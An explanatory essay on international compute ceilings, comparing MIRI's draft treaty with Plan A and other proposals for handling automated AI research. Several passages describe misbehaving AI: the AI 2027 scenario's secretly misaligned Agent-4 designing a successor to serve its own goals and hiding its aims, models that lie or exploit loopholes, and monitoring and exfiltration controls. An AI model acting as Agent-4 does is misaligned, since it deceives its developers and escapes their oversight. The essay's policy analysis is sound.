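# Automated AI research as the threshold for an international compute ceiling

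## What a compute ceiling is and why AI research became a candidate for its level

A compute ceiling is a legal limit on the computation anyone may use to train an AI model. So far it exists only in proposals. Its advocates want governments to adopt one by international agreement because they expect that AI companies will otherwise build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. Some advocates would set the level according to what a model just beneath it could do. They most want to keep such models from being capable of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop further AI systems.

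In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out one detailed version of a compute ceiling in a draft treaty with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

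### Counting the computation

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them through repeated arithmetic over a body of data. Each arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these steps. People often confuse this total with the speed of the chips, which is measured in operations per second. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) compare the total to the distance a car has covered and chip speed to the car's speed. A few chips running for a long time can reach the same total as many chips running briefly.

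Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each is rated at 989 trillion operations per second, so together they can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. Running continuously at that rate, they reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over a week and 10^24 FLOP in about 730 days. Real training runs do not sustain full rated speed without a break, and at half speed the times are about two weeks and four years. A company with 1,600 of these chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week at full speed.

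The figure of sixteen chips comes from the draft treaty, which lets anyone keep up to that many outside monitored buildings. The 730 days are therefore roughly how long someone cheating on a small scale would need to reach the forbidden size. For comparison, Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they rated as near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

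Developers use compute at several stages, and a ceiling treats those stages differently. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. Post-training is any further training of that model, for instance on a narrower set of examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Inference is running the finished model. A single inference uses far less compute than training. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP for one inference, a ratio of a trillion to one. But a service with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use more compute on inference than on training.

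A ceiling on training does not restrict inference, so the public can keep using the AI tools it already has. This makes the proposal much easier to win support for, but it also means the ceiling does nothing about abilities that existing models already have.

Advice on whether to count post-training compute has changed within a couple of years. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, advised regulators to count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute. A year later Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre that Heim also worked on, reported that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened. Developers were getting more of their gains from later stages of training and from letting models compute for longer before answering. The study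 recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to the parameters of the deployed model. This seems the safer basis for a ceiling, because a limit on pre-training alone would encourage developers to shift compute to post-training. Scher and colleagues count both stages and add a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on the post-training of existing models.

The other complication is algorithmic progress: better methods and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take 10^22 in a little over four years, which the sixteen chips could perform in about a week. A ceiling written as a fixed number would then permit more capable models every year. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into AI algorithms,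 which is its most controversial part.

### Ceilings and reporting thresholds

Laws already in force use compute thresholds to impose duties on developers, not to cap training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, and so to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, and may contest the classification. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

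California's SB 53 covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The rule on internal use bears on automated AI research because most of that work would happen before any release.

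A developer that meets all these duties may train a model of any size. The first American rule of this type, a 2023 executive order, also set no limit on size. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The draft treaty combines the two devices. It forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, though its technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving vehicles. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must submit their code and data in advance and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers have no duties. The proposed ban would start at a tenth of the compute that triggers European duties and a hundredth of the Californian threshold.

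Setting the wrong number also has different consequences for a reporting threshold than for a ceiling. If a reporting threshold is too low, some companies fill in forms for harmless models, and if it is too high, the regulator can lower it later. If a ceiling is too low, useful models never get built, and if it is too high, someone may build the system it was meant to prevent before it can be lowered.

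### Why limit size when the worry is capability

A compute ceiling limits the size of training runs as a proxy for limiting what models can do. MIRI, in a post explaining its choice of numbers, grants that limiting capability directly would be better. But developers learn what a model can do after they have trained it, and by then, on MIRI's view, it may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it starts, and outsiders can check it because runs of this size need many expensive, specialised chips.

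Scaling laws are a partial exception to this ignorance. They link the compute spent on pre-training a model to its error in predicting text it has not seen, and companies use them to forecast that error for a large training run from the results of small ones. But the laws don't predict whether the model will be able to plan a cyberattack or run a research project. They also hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are currently improving quickly.

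Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but would not use them to set a ceiling. They describe training compute as a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. In their view, it can serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but tests of the model itself should generally decide which safeguards apply. They accept precautionary measures tied to compute only if regulators can remove any that prove unnecessary. A ceiling rules out testing the models above it, because they are never trained.

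Much of this disagreement depends on whether a developer can safely hold and study a dangerous model before releasing it. If it can, testing is clearly better than a compute limit, because it measures what people care about. If an untested model could do serious harm inside the company that trained it, some limit has to apply before training, and compute is the most practical one. This argument supports having a compute limit but gives little help in choosing its level. MIRI says nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and it calls its own figure a gamble. It argues that this uncertainty calls for caution, just as a driver in fog should brake if he knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead.

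### The work of AI research

AI research runs in a cycle. Researchers come up with an idea, perhaps a different mix of training data or a change to how the model learns from its mistakes. They write the code for it and run an experiment, usually on a small model because testing every idea at full scale would cost too much. They then check whether the change helped, whether the improvement was real, and whether it will hold in a larger model. The changes that pass go into the next large model.

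AI systems can automate AI research to different degrees. The lowest is assistance, where people do the research and use AI to write a function, find a bug or summarise a paper. At a higher degree, AI systems do most of the engineering, including building experiments, running them and fixing what breaks, while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. At the highest degree, AI systems do all of the research, including deciding what to try next and designing the next model.

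These degrees are rough, and a treaty would need more precise definitions, but they show why people discussing "automated AI research" so often misunderstand each other. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, several leading companies report that AI generates most of their new code, but no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. People can therefore say that automation is well under way if they mean the engineering, or that it has not happened if they mean the whole cycle. The paper adds that the companies publish no systematic figures on how much this use of AI speeds up their progress.

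### From Good's argument to treaty drafts

The idea that machines might improve machines dates back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good published an essay titled *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

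Good's machine had to outdo people at everything. In the version of his argument that matters for a ceiling, a system need only be good at AI research for the loop to begin, whatever it lacks elsewhere. If that is right, the point to worry about comes before superintelligence, possibly well before it. Whether the loop would then speed up or gradually stop is a separate and disputed question. Good's reasoning does not settle it, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

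For decades the argument gave governments nothing to regulate. That changed when progress in AI came to depend on huge training runs, because regulators can count the runs and can hope to track the chips they use. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a moratorium aimed at AI that outperforms human reasoning, and it borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) used the term "Compute Pause Button" for the combined technical means of stopping runs above a chosen size, such as export controls, licences and restrictions built into the hardware.

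Scher and colleagues set an earlier target. They want to halt progress before any system could automate AI research, partly because of the feedback loop and partly because such systems would weaken the treaty. Automated researchers could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for the missing chips. They would also complicate the ban on algorithm research. Scher and colleagues consider that ban feasible because so few people have the skills, likely thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors can interview people, but a widely available model that did the same work would be much harder to track. Because the model would do that work through inference, a limit on new training would come too late to stop it.

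Current policy proposals fall into four groups. The first would set an international compute ceiling low enough that no new model could do much of the work of AI research. The second would let automation go ahead at a pace that governments and companies agree on. The third would regulate automated research itself, with rules on what AI systems may do inside the companies that develop them and who must supervise them. The fourth would set no such ceiling for now, because its supporters doubt that the danger is well enough established to justify one.

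## The case for stopping below automated AI research

Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who wrote the draft treaty, make the most detailed case for a low ceiling. It starts from their belief that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can work out from the billions of numbers that training produces why a model did something or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. The problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, which researchers call "alignment", is far from solved. Current models sometimes lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts to stop them. With a far more capable system, people might not get the chance to correct a mistake.

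Scher and colleagues don't defend this view in full, and they think a halt makes sense even to someone who finds it overstated. Many researchers put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and governments act against much smaller risks in the nuclear industry. A halt would also limit other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI by criminals or states. But the world would give up useful AI systems, the United States would give up its technological lead, and investors would lose money. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million would have little reason to accept these losses.

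### Why the line comes before automated research

Scher and colleagues argue against carrying on until models look dangerous, because a dangerous ability might come to light only in a finished model. They think that would be too late if the ability were doing AI research, mostly because of how that ability would affect enforcement.

A limit on training is relatively easy to check. With 2025 methods, chips training a model have to exchange data much faster than chips running one. If inspectors allow only slow connections between the chips in a data centre, its owner can keep running existing models there but can't train a large new one. Inspectors have no similar way to tell whether a model is answering customers' questions or designing a better training algorithm, because both are inference. Some AI companies already monitor how people use their models, for example to catch attempts to make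 biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues doubt that this monitoring is comprehensive. Once a model could do AI research, governments would have to supervise what people do with AI as well as what companies train.

The model's research could also offset the limits on hardware, and a single discovery might be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. After another improvement of that size, sixteen H100 chips could train a model as capable as a present-day 10^24 FLOP model in about 100 days instead of two years. People rarely make discoveries on this scale, but whoever had an automated researcher could run many copies of it to search for one.

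If such a model spread, it would also undermine the ban on algorithm research, which relies on keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to building the most capable models. Governments can interview these people, track where they work, pay them to do something else and offer asylum to anyone who reports a violation. They can do none of this with a model that anyone can download. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives this as the reason for singling out AI research among worrying AI abilities. A secret project using automated researchers would presumably also employ fewer people, and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

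These arguments don't require an intelligence explosion. If automated research doubled the speed of AI progress and the speed then stayed there, governments would still have to supervise inference, better algorithms would still weaken the ceiling, and a research ban would still be hard to verify. So someone who doubts that AI progress would run away can accept much of the case, as long as they think superintelligence is dangerous. Scher and colleagues do expect a feedback loop that might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. In the post that launched the draft, they wrote that AI capabilities would probably run away before anyone had solved alignment.

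The argument requires that no capable automated researcher exists when the treaty takes effect. The treaty leaves existing models in use because its drafters thought these models were not yet a serious problem. In August 2025 the drafters wrote that using them did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. If that stops being true before governments sign, a limit on new training will no longer be enough, and governments would need the more invasive controls on inference that the draft tries to avoid. Delay therefore makes this treaty less adequate, even for people who become more worried about AI in the meantime.

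Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because the dangerous amount of compute is unknown. They put the ceiling well below the largest models of 2025, at a level where a training run cost about a million dollars. MIRI says the aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially raising the risk of catastrophe. The team hopes the dangerous level lies above the best existing models, and would keep new models below the current frontier only because it can't tell how far above. It concedes that too low a ceiling would waste a huge amount of value.

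Some AI developers hope to use automated researchers to solve alignment, in which case a short pause might be enough. OpenAI had a team with this goal, since disbanded, and it is a focus of alignment work at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if companies were much more cautious than they are today, but they would not count on it. Early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and building better ones would increase the risk that the research is supposed to remove. The early systems may also be misaligned, and developers would then have to get honest work out of systems that did not share their goals. The most important disagreement between MIRI and those who would let automation go ahead is probably whether people could keep control in that situation.

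### What the draft treaty requires

The draft treaty's first article forbids members to develop superintelligence or to let anyone in their territory do so. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so if a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation, members will presume that it is trying to build superintelligence.

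The drafters' stated aim is to stop short of automated AI research, but none of the treaty's articles mentions it. They set general limits on training and research instead. The most direct reference is in the commentary on model testing, which suggests that inspectors search training data for signs that a developer is preparing a model to automate AI research. Leaving the term out of the articles means negotiators don't have to agree on a definition. But if a small, permitted model turned out to be an excellent AI researcher, no clause would treat it as a violation. Officials would have to discover the model's ability in tests and then decide whether to pause similar training runs or lower the thresholds.

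For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the facility, and either side can refuse. The developer may use only methods from an approved list. This keeps new algorithms out of the larger permitted models, and using an unlisted method would be evidence of forbidden research. The treaty's technical body may also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

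The cap on post-training is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, because so many large models already exist. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and the developers of many of them had published the parameters for anyone to download. Governments can't realistically stop people from running those copies, but the drafters think governments can prevent large modifications.

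This cap may matter as much as the main ceiling for stopping automated research. Training a strong existing model further on research tasks could well take less compute than any other way of getting an automated AI researcher. The cap is also easier to break in secret than the main ceiling. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen unmonitored chips would reach the cap in about 73 days, a tenth of the time they would need to reach the main ceiling.

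The treaty restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many small sites. The technical body decides which research governments must monitor and which they must ban. A ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains legal unless it advances general abilities.

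Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. The act made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen had worked it out. Courts have never settled whether this rule is compatible with the US Constitution's protection of speech, which weakens the precedent. A ban on AI research would also affect a much larger and more open field than nuclear weapons research.

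Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100 chips and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would affect many institutions that have never built a frontier model. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips, but they would still own them and could use them remotely. If inspectors couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

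The 120 days look optimistic. Scher and colleagues include a schedule for locating the chips in an appendix. It starts with clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, reaches those of more than 100 by day 100, and allows two years for the smallest clusters the treaty covers. They say clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but those below 100 may be quite difficult. Someone cheating with a few dozen chips could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, though a training run at the ceiling would still take them many months.

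Officials would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is easier because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. They would be its only members at first, and MIRI says this might never change. Each could veto anything the technical body proposes. The body's director could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

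Scher and colleagues give the United States and China so much power because a halt would not last unless both took part. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, developers in some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The consensus rule creates a gap in the inspection system. A member that suspects cheating can request an inspection at short notice, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council must agree unanimously, so as written, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. An inspected country also has a say in who the inspectors are. The draft partly makes up for this by having both powers run their own intelligence operations and giving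 them everything the technical body learns. The two countries most able to build superintelligence would therefore largely rely on spies and whistleblowers to check on each other. Arms control treaties have used intelligence this way before, but mostly to count missiles and warheads, which are harder to hide than a research project.

Treaty members may respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project in any country, including one outside the treaty, with sanctions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military strikes on data centres. The attacking state must explain itself publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop when the threat has ended, and the other members agree not to retaliate. A country may leave the treaty with twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

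Scher and colleagues accept that no government would sign this today. They outline a gradual path, starting with a joint declaration by the United States and China, followed by confidential exchanges about their most powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after the two countries had tested ways of verifying them. Arms control has often developed this way, but the gradual approach doesn't fit easily with an argument that depends on acting before automated researchers exist. If the early stages took five years, automated researchers might arrive before the binding limits did.

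### How other proposals treat automated research

Andrea Miotti's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and starts regulation at 10^21 FLOP. It too covers automated AI research only through general limits. Its definitions mention AI development once, in a list of things that a superintelligence might do better than people. The treaty bans human-level AI and superintelligence by name, but it has no separate rule for a system that is good at AI research and mediocre at everything else.

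Miotti is stricter than MIRI about existing models. His treaty would forbid anyone to possess or use a system above the ceiling, which would have outlawed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. This would be very unpopular, but it covers a case that MIRI's treaty leaves open, in which a company has already trained a large model that can do AI research. He is more lenient about algorithms and includes no ban on research. Instead, he expects governments to lower the ceiling at yearly reviews as methods improve. This avoids policing scientists, but the ceiling would keep falling, and eventually inspectors would have to look for training runs small enough to hide.

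In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that AI systems cross a critical threshold when they become as good at AI research as human researchers. He expects runaway growth in capabilities to follow and suggests that it may already have begun. Yet the systems he wants to prohibit are those that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. Automated research is one of his reasons for the prohibition, which he would enforce through general caps on compute.

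Aguirre would cap the computation used to run AI systems as well as to train them, partly to stop them from operating too fast. The cap on running systems would slow down an already-trained automated researcher, which a ceiling on training cannot do. It would also restrict ordinary commercial use, so companies would probably fight it harder than a ceiling on training. He would also hold developers strictly liable if their systems combine all three properties, which would give them a financial reason to build more limited tools.

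*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is the most direct of these proposals. It would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, in addition to limiting compute. Because this rule concerns what a system does, it would apply to small models as well as large ones, and it would still work if governments had set the compute ceiling too high. Its weakness is that someone has to distinguish forbidden research from other uses of AI, a problem MIRI hopes to avoid by stopping earlier.

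### Ending the halt, and the risk of authoritarian abuse

The draft treaty has no expiry date, and its articles give no criteria for lifting the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest some in their main text. Alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving the problems they take on, and experts should agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments should have strong controls against misuse. Development would then resume in a cautious project under global monitoring. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power before it resumes.

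All this could take decades. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They prefer a treaty that can last longer than necessary to one that ends too soon, but they admit it might break down while it is still needed. Leaders could one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

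Critics worry that governments could abuse these powers in the meantime. Governments would know where nearly all the world's AI chips are, read developers' code and track individual researchers. The technical body would normally keep detailed test results secret. A government could use this access and secrecy to harass scientists it disliked, or to keep the best AI for its own police and army. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the treaty could serve authoritarian purposes.

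The Effective Altruism Forum post *alignment to evil* raises a further worry about how the halt would end. Governments would set up the shutdown, so they would also decide the terms for resuming. Authoritarians could take over a project that used the extra time to solve alignment, and a superintelligence that faithfully obeyed them might produce a dystopia. The draft treaty's voting rules partly support this worry. Raising the ceiling would require both the United States and China to agree, so either could prolong the halt or demand concessions for ending it. Citizens of other countries would have very little influence.

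Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more likely than a halt to end in authoritarian rule. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little public oversight and few ways to remove them. A halt gives the world time to create institutions that could prevent this. They add that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of some nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people. They think governments could limit abuse of any new powers by defining them narrowly, making their use transparent and sharing control between countries.

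The comparison with a company-owned superintelligence is fair, but it applies only if the company aligns its system. Scher and colleagues consider that unlikely on the current path, and if they are right, the alternative to their treaty is extinction rather than tyranny. The reply is therefore aimed mainly at people who are more optimistic about alignment, and they may still prefer several competing companies under democratic governments to a council on which China holds a permanent veto. The American examples are less helpful because they show that a democracy can hold powers like these, while the critics worry about how governments would use them.

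Transparency and narrow powers would help prevent everyday abuse, such as an official using the chip register to punish a political opponent. They would do less to prevent abuse when the halt ends and the governments in charge decide who builds superintelligence and for whose benefit. Scher and colleagues leave that decision to future leaders. They could reasonably say that nobody can write the terms decades ahead, but anyone who signs the treaty would then have to trust governments that don't exist yet.

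## The case for letting automation proceed at an agreed pace

MIRI's halt could last for decades. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, doubts that a deal between the United States and China would survive that long. The group would instead let AI companies build better systems at a pace both governments accept, and use those systems for alignment research while the deal lasts. Models able to do AI research would arrive within a few years of signing, with both governments' permission.

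The AI Futures Project published the proposal in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that its authors recommend rather than predict. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country behaves as the authors think it really would, and cheats when it has reason to.

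### The stages of Plan A

In the late 2020s, the American government is alarmed by AI progress but fears that China would take the lead if only American companies slowed down. It therefore proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar worries and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

The two countries first establish where the world's AI chips are. Inspectors could find an estimated 98.5% of the existing stock. The chips go into licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, put its initial cost at less than $10 billion. After that, monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

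Then, for about six months in 2029, nobody may do AI research that needs large amounts of compute. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, describes this halt as similar to MIRI's proposal. Governments can enforce the halt with declarations and physical inspections, without having to show each other their algorithms.

Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling that the United States and China raise together. The ceiling limits what models can do, not the FLOP used to train them. Existing companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek still train the models and sell access to them, and people everywhere can use them. Each country regulates its own companies, while the others check that it is keeping to the agreement. This arrangement is looser than MIRI's Executive Council, although the two governments still have to agree on each increase.

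In the mid-2030s they stop raising the ceiling, once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts but cheaper and much faster. Enormous numbers of these systems then work on alignment and on most of the world's other problems. In the scenario, people are confident enough in the results by about 2040 to give aligned AI systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards. If alignment is still unsolved by then, the pause can continue indefinitely. Plan A would then also become a long halt, but with vast numbers of expert-level AI systems already at work.

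Even under this slowdown, the economy would grow faster than any country's ever has. In the scenario, output grows by about 85% in a single year in the early 2030s, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by 2036–37. Governments tax the proceeds to pay every citizen a dividend, and cap growth at one doubling a year so that neither power can outgrow the other. Alexander thinks this abundance makes the plan easier to win support for, since people who want faster progress would get more of it than they now expect.

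The growth figures are among the least secure parts of the scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a review that takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, grants that the plan is probably optimistic about how fast AI would change the economy, but says the recommendations would stay the same. That seems right for the technical parts. Slower growth would make the politics harder, because governments would have less new wealth to compensate people who lose their jobs and less to offer countries that join.

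### Automated researchers under supervision

Kokotajlo says Plan A's first principle is to buy time. He wants AI research to continue at a regular pace, with progress every year, and wants governments to forbid intelligence explosions. Unlike MIRI's treaty, the plan would therefore let companies build and use automated researchers, but it would limit how quickly those researchers' discoveries turn into more capable models.

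To make this possible, the plan separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run approved models for customers and do almost all of the world's ordinary AI work. Research data centres run experiments and training. AI systems that do AI research may run only in research data centres, because they need direct access to that compute. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* puts automated AI research in its "extreme risk" category, above research relevant to engineered pandemics, and requires special controls on it. Governments would log other dangerous uses, such as designing chip-making equipment, but would let most customers keep their conversations private.

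Nearly everything that happens in the research data centres would be public. Companies would have to reveal their algorithms, code and experiments, and anyone could buy compute there and study unfinished models. The models' parameters and much of the training data would stay secret. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing traffic would make models harder to steal.

Alexander's claim that smuggling a model out over the network would take decades can be true only of extremely large models. At one megabyte per second, a thief using the whole connection could move a terabyte in under two weeks. The rule that everything sent out must also go into a public database is probably a better protection, because outsiders might notice the theft.

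Publishing algorithms is almost the opposite of MIRI's ban on algorithm research. The AI Futures Project accepts that openness would help secret projects. It very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under its preferred rules, 47% if governments kept the research inside secure sites and released edited reports, and 14% if researchers could not leave the sites or communicate with anyone outside. On these figures, full publication would give secret projects fairly little extra help compared with the middle option, since nearly half of the progress would leak anyway. The authors say they are not security experts and would like security experts to make their own forecasts.

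They accept the leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. Officials would constantly have to decide which capabilities were too dangerous and which new algorithms to forbid. If the research stayed secret, the only well-informed people they could ask would work for the companies they were regulating. With public research, academics and rival companies could check a developer's claim that a new model was safe. More alignment researchers could also experiment on the best models, which few people outside the leading companies can do today.

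Openness would also weaken the motive to race. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this text for signs of bad intentions. A company might get better performance from a model that reasons in numbers people can't read, and each company fears that a rival will do it first. If every company had to publish its methods, the first to make this change would soon lose its advantage but would still be unable to read its model's reasoning. This argument is persuasive for methods that are easy to copy. But a company might still profit from being the first to use its own invention well, so openness would reduce the incentive to race, not remove it.

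Besides using incentives, governments in Plan A would hold back algorithmic progress directly and try to get most of the improvement in AI from larger training runs, because they can monitor chips but can't take back a published idea. Plan A therefore needs training compute to grow during the years when a ceiling like MIRI's would hold it fixed. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, total compute in the scenario increases about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, which would make any race much faster if the deal broke down.

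A developer might still discover only after training that a model exceeds the ceiling. Plan A deals with this by raising the ceiling gradually and keeping new models inside guarded data centres, where other AI systems watch them. Alexander admits that these controls would not contain a superintelligence. The plan therefore needs each step to be small enough that people can still contain a model that turns out better than expected. Governments could not be sure of containing such a model if algorithms improved in large jumps.

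### The same authors' earlier forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives automated research a very different role. In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research while racing against China. One of these systems, Agent-4, is secretly misaligned and designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. OpenBrain trusts Agent-4 enough to deploy Agent-5. In the main ending, humanity goes extinct. In the alternative ending, the company pulls back at a crucial moment. Mowshowitz compares this to a desperate last throw in a football game.

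The early models in *AI 2027* use more training compute than any ceiling discussed so far would allow. OpenBrain trains one with 10^27 FLOP in late 2025, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and is building data centres for a run ten times larger. *AI 2027* is a forecast of what companies would do and proposes no limit at these levels.

Plan A lets AI systems do the same kind of work in different conditions. An AI system like Agent-4 would do its research in a monitored data centre, AI systems from other companies and countries would observe it, and the public could examine the code it wrote. No company would have to use a design it didn't understand to keep up with a rival. Kokotajlo also wants AI to spread through the rest of the economy before it automates AI research. He complains that the companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they automated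 them last.

The change of conditions would help only if people could detect a problem like Agent-4's. Kokotajlo warns that a clever misaligned system might realise that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needed to. Slower research gives people longer to look for deception, but they may still lack a method that works.

### Why not stop for longer

The AI Futures Project calls the alternative, an extended shutdown, "Plan S". Some versions would last indefinitely. The version the group finds most attractive would stop AI from becoming more capable for at least three to five years, then let development resume more slowly than under Plan A. The group considers Plan S much better than the present race and disagrees with its supporters mainly about how to use the time.

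Their main objection to a halt is that treaties end. Alexander points to the START agreements on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before the last of them expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed, the race would restart, perhaps between countries that had become more hostile. In the discussion under Mowshowitz's review, a member of the Plan A team estimated about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040.

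Alexander has other reasons for not waiting too long. A government might have hidden a small share of its chips, which could eventually be enough for a secret project. Better chips and algorithms would also make dangerous training runs cheaper, until a university laboratory could do one and nobody could verify a ban. Alexander adds, as his own view, that a world without advanced AI remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. For these reasons, he thinks a delay could last decades but not centuries.

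The case for moving faster depends on AI systems being able to help with alignment, and Kokotajlo thinks their help would be necessary. He considers a few months far too short to solve the problem, because developers would probably need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and might have to restart training with a different design. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone, but finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could finish the work in a few years.

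Suppose a deal collapses after three years. Under Plan S, researchers would have had three years to work with help from existing models. Under Plan A, they would also have had help from increasingly capable AI, and experience with systems closer to the dangerous ones. That extra help could be very valuable if the systems did the work honestly and most of the remaining problems were ones that AI is good at solving. But if alignment depends on rare conceptual insights that AI systems can't yet produce, Plan A would have added risk for little benefit.

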